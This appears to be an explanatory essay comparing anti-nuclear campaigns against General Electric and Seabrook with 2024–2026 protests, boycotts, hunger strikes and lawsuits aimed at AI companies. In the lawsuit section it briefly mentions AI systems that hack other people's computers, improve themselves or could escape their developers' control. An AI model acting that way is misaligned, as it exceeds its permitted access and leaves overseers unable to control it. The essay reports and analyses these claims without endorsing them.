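Private companies built nuclear weapons as well as reactors. Among other things, General Electric ran a government plant in Florida that made neutron generators, which help start a warhead's chain reaction. In 1986 INFACT, an American group that had earlier led a boycott of Nestlé over infant formula, called for a boycott of General Electric until it stopped working on nuclear weapons.

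General Electric was a good target because it also sold light bulbs, refrigerators and medical scanners. Shoppers couldn't boycott its weapons directly, but they could easily choose another brand of light bulb, and a single hospital's decision to buy scanners elsewhere could cost the company millions of dollars. In 1992 *Deadly Deception*, INFACT's film about the company's weapons work, won an Academy Award. That November General Electric agreed to sell its aerospace business to Martin Marietta for about $3 billion. INFACT declared victory and ended the boycott in 1993.

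The boycott may have made General Electric more eager to sell, but the Cold War had just ended, military budgets were falling, and the company regularly sold businesses that no longer suited it. More importantly, Martin Marietta took over the Florida plant, and the government still got its neutron generators. At most, the boycott changed who did the work. It could not have reduced the number of warheads, because the government set that number.

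AI companies decide for themselves what to build, so a boycott could in principle affect the technology directly. But campaigners would still have to stop a competitor from taking over the boycotted company's customers, as Martin Marietta took over the contracts.

### What AI protesters asked for and what they got

AI campaigners have tried most of these methods since 2024. The table leaves out rallies held mainly to demand a law, such as the October 20 walkout.

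| Action | Demand | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's office, from 2024 | A permanent ban on AI as capable as humans | Kept working; police arrested several blockaders |
| Hunger strike at Anthropic, September 2025 | Stop developing frontier AI | Kept developing it |
| Hunger strike at Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A promise to stop releasing frontier models if other labs stop too | Made no promise at the time; its chief executive expressed support for a joint slowdown in 2026 |
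| Stop the AI Race rally at Anthropic, March 2026 | A commitment from chief executives to pause if everyone else does | Backed a joint pause in June, under strict conditions |
| QuitGPT boycott, 2026 | An end to OpenAI's political influence | No change that campaigners can clearly claim |
| Hunger strike at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any one of eight conditions, including a warning on every product | Had met none of them by December 2 |
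| Lawsuit against five companies, November 2026 | A court order against developing more advanced AI | Meta declined to comment; the others did not respond at first |

The conditional demands came closest to success. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the March rally drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In June, Anthropic said it would be good to have the option of a pause, provided that "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). This is close to what the marchers had asked for. The rally probably did little to cause the statement, since Amodei had already said something similar before it and Anthropic's stated reason was that AI might soon be able to build its successors.

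Protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, 2026, the day its shares began trading. Katsuyama (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* that AI researchers were among them. Police arrested some of the protesters, according to Pho (2026) in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, but the offering went ahead.

When a company goes public, campaigners gain some new ways to reach its investors, since shareholders can ask questions and propose resolutions. Nervous investors helped ruin the owners of the Seabrook nuclear plant by raising their borrowing costs. In October 1979, thousands of activists blocked Wall Street to ask investors to abandon nuclear power. AI companies are in a much stronger position because investors are still eager to fund them. About 40 percent of the stock market's value is now tied to expectations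 about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If investors lost confidence, the labs could slow sharply, but many people's retirement savings would also suffer, and few politicians would want to be responsible for that loss.

Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates on November 23 about his hunger strike outside Anthropic, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). The strike had reached its tenth day by December 2. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists his conditions. Some are far beyond the company's power, such as a ratified treaty that halts AI research. Anthropic could meet another on its own by putting a notice headed "AI might kill everyone" on each of its products. The company had already warned investors about this possibility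 in its prospectus, so Callender can reasonably ask why it should tell customers less.

But a warning label wouldn't slow development, and a long hunger strike can permanently damage a person's health. Callender told reporters it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to continue for more than 40 days (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). A company that expects more strikes if it gives in has a reason to wait, so a hunger strike is a very dangerous way to ask for a label.

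QuitGPT asked people to delete ChatGPT over OpenAI's political influence, including its president's donations. QuitGPT's website, *Bleeding the Future*, says the boycott inspired millions of people to do so, but gives no independent figures. If two million people deleted it and one in twenty of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $24 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. The rest would have been free users, so losing them might even save the company money.

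Many of the users who left presumably switched to another chatbot, which counts as a success for a campaign against OpenAI's politics but does almost nothing to slow AI. A boycott by large customers, such as universities or hospital chains, would hurt the company more, as it did with General Electric's scanners. The organizers have since turned to asking politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, and more than 50 groups have joined them.

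### Asking a court for a freeze

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were Irreplaceable's education fund, Public Citizen, the children's safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The Alliance for Secure AI had declined to endorse Sanders and Casar's bill two months earlier, so its request for something at least as drastic is somewhat surprising.

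The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or surpasses humans
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers
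- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the public's health or use of property. Their evidence includes the recent break-ins and the executives' own warnings. The companies would have to explain in court why a danger their chief executives describe in public is not serious enough to justify an order.

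The plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. No statute expressly forbids training a powerful model, so they have to persuade a judge that existing law does. Private groups can sue under California's law only if they have lost money or property, which is presumably why these groups say the danger has forced them to divert resources from other work. The hacking claims look strongest because they concern harm that has already happened, but a judge who accepted them could order better containment and let development continue.

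States may have a better chance because they don't have to prove a loss of their own. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued for penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models share human values. OpenAI told Florida that it had paused its most advanced training, but the pause soon ended. Its spokesman added that rules should cover the whole industry, "not just one company."

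Even a failed lawsuit can produce useful documents, because courts can order companies to hand over internal records. Hearings over the Seabrook nuclear plant also cost the utility money every month they lasted. A lawsuit would put less financial pressure on an AI company, which can keep training models during the case and can easily afford the legal fees.

### Can one company stop alone?

AI companies usually reply that stopping on their own would achieve nothing. Anthropic has said a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation Anthropic wants. OpenAI says no single lab should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a July petition, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies similarly cited "intense competitive pressure" and asked the US government to support an international way to slow down.

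The argument is mostly right about the size of the effect. If the leading company is three months ahead of the next one and stops for a year, the second company catches up after three months and then moves ahead, so the halt delays the frontier by only about three months. As with China, the delay would be somewhat longer if the rivals had been learning from the leader.

Protesters who defeated a utility stopped a reactor. At Seabrook, for instance, no rival utility was waiting to build another one if the owner gave up. But defeating one AI lab may only change which company builds the next model, and this may be the biggest difference between the two campaigns.

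The argument is also convenient, since every company can use it to justify continuing. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) notes that the leading startups could in theory slow down at any time, and that OpenAI has already stopped some of its work twice. Some steps also seem to spread from one company to another. According to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026), when Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would too. Such a promise requires a company to give up far less than a halt would, which is probably why it was easy to copy.

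The obvious solution is for the companies to stop together, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) warned in June that the law might prevent a joint pause. On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over Amodei's proposal and the other executives' public agreement with it. They argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

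The companies therefore face one lawsuit for not stopping and another for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss safety. Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Altman thinks some of the work can start without a waiver.

A law or court order that bound every lab would avoid the problem, because companies that obey it are not conspiring. Protesters at a single company should probably ask for things it can do alone, such as admitting evaluators, publishing incidents, supporting a binding law or promising to stop if its rivals do. Protests at one company can't produce a pause by themselves, but they can make it harder for the company to lobby privately against regulation it publicly calls for.

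### The radical flank

Some activists find such demands far too modest for a danger they consider deadly. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the movement's sense of urgency and its willingness to take drastic measures. Whether those measures would help depends partly on the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's most confrontational members affect support for its moderates.

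Confrontation may draw attention to an issue and make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it may make people dislike the whole movement. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found in 2022 that Americans who read about a radical group became more supportive of a moderate group with the same cause, because of the contrast in tactics. But these were survey experiments that clearly described two separate groups, and they left out the other consequences of real confrontation, including injuries, prosecutions and hostile laws.

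Evidence from real protests is more mixed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the protests, and the group itself declared it had failed. Researchers at Social Change Lab nevertheless credit the group with drawing attention to insulation and helping more moderate groups make progress. Social Change Lab studies protest because it thinks protest can be valuable, so its conclusion deserves some caution.

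Violent protest has a worse record. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied American protests of the 1960s and found that nonviolent protests increased support for civil rights, especially when the authorities attacked the protesters, while violent protests reduced it. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans in 1968, possibly enough to decide the presidential election.

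AI campaigns have already had to respond to threats and violence. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because an activist had allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. On April 10, 2026, someone attacked Altman's home during the night, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment."

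Transformer reports that some people on social media cheered the attack, while AI safety groups quickly condemned it. Moderate groups need to keep distancing themselves from supporters of violence, because few people could tell PauseAI from Stop AI. If the public can't tell a movement's factions apart, it has no reason to prefer the moderate one, and an attack harms them all. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with its new director of public engagement after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down the labs, language he said he regretted.

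Attacks are wrong whatever their effect on opinion, and they would also fail to stop AI, because a company can replace an executive and its rivals would continue. They would be especially self-defeating for this movement because they would frighten the employees who signed the July petition, among others. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) reports that, according to Callender, several Anthropic employees who spoke with him outside the building were sympathetic. Employees would be unlikely to stop and talk if they were afraid of the protesters.
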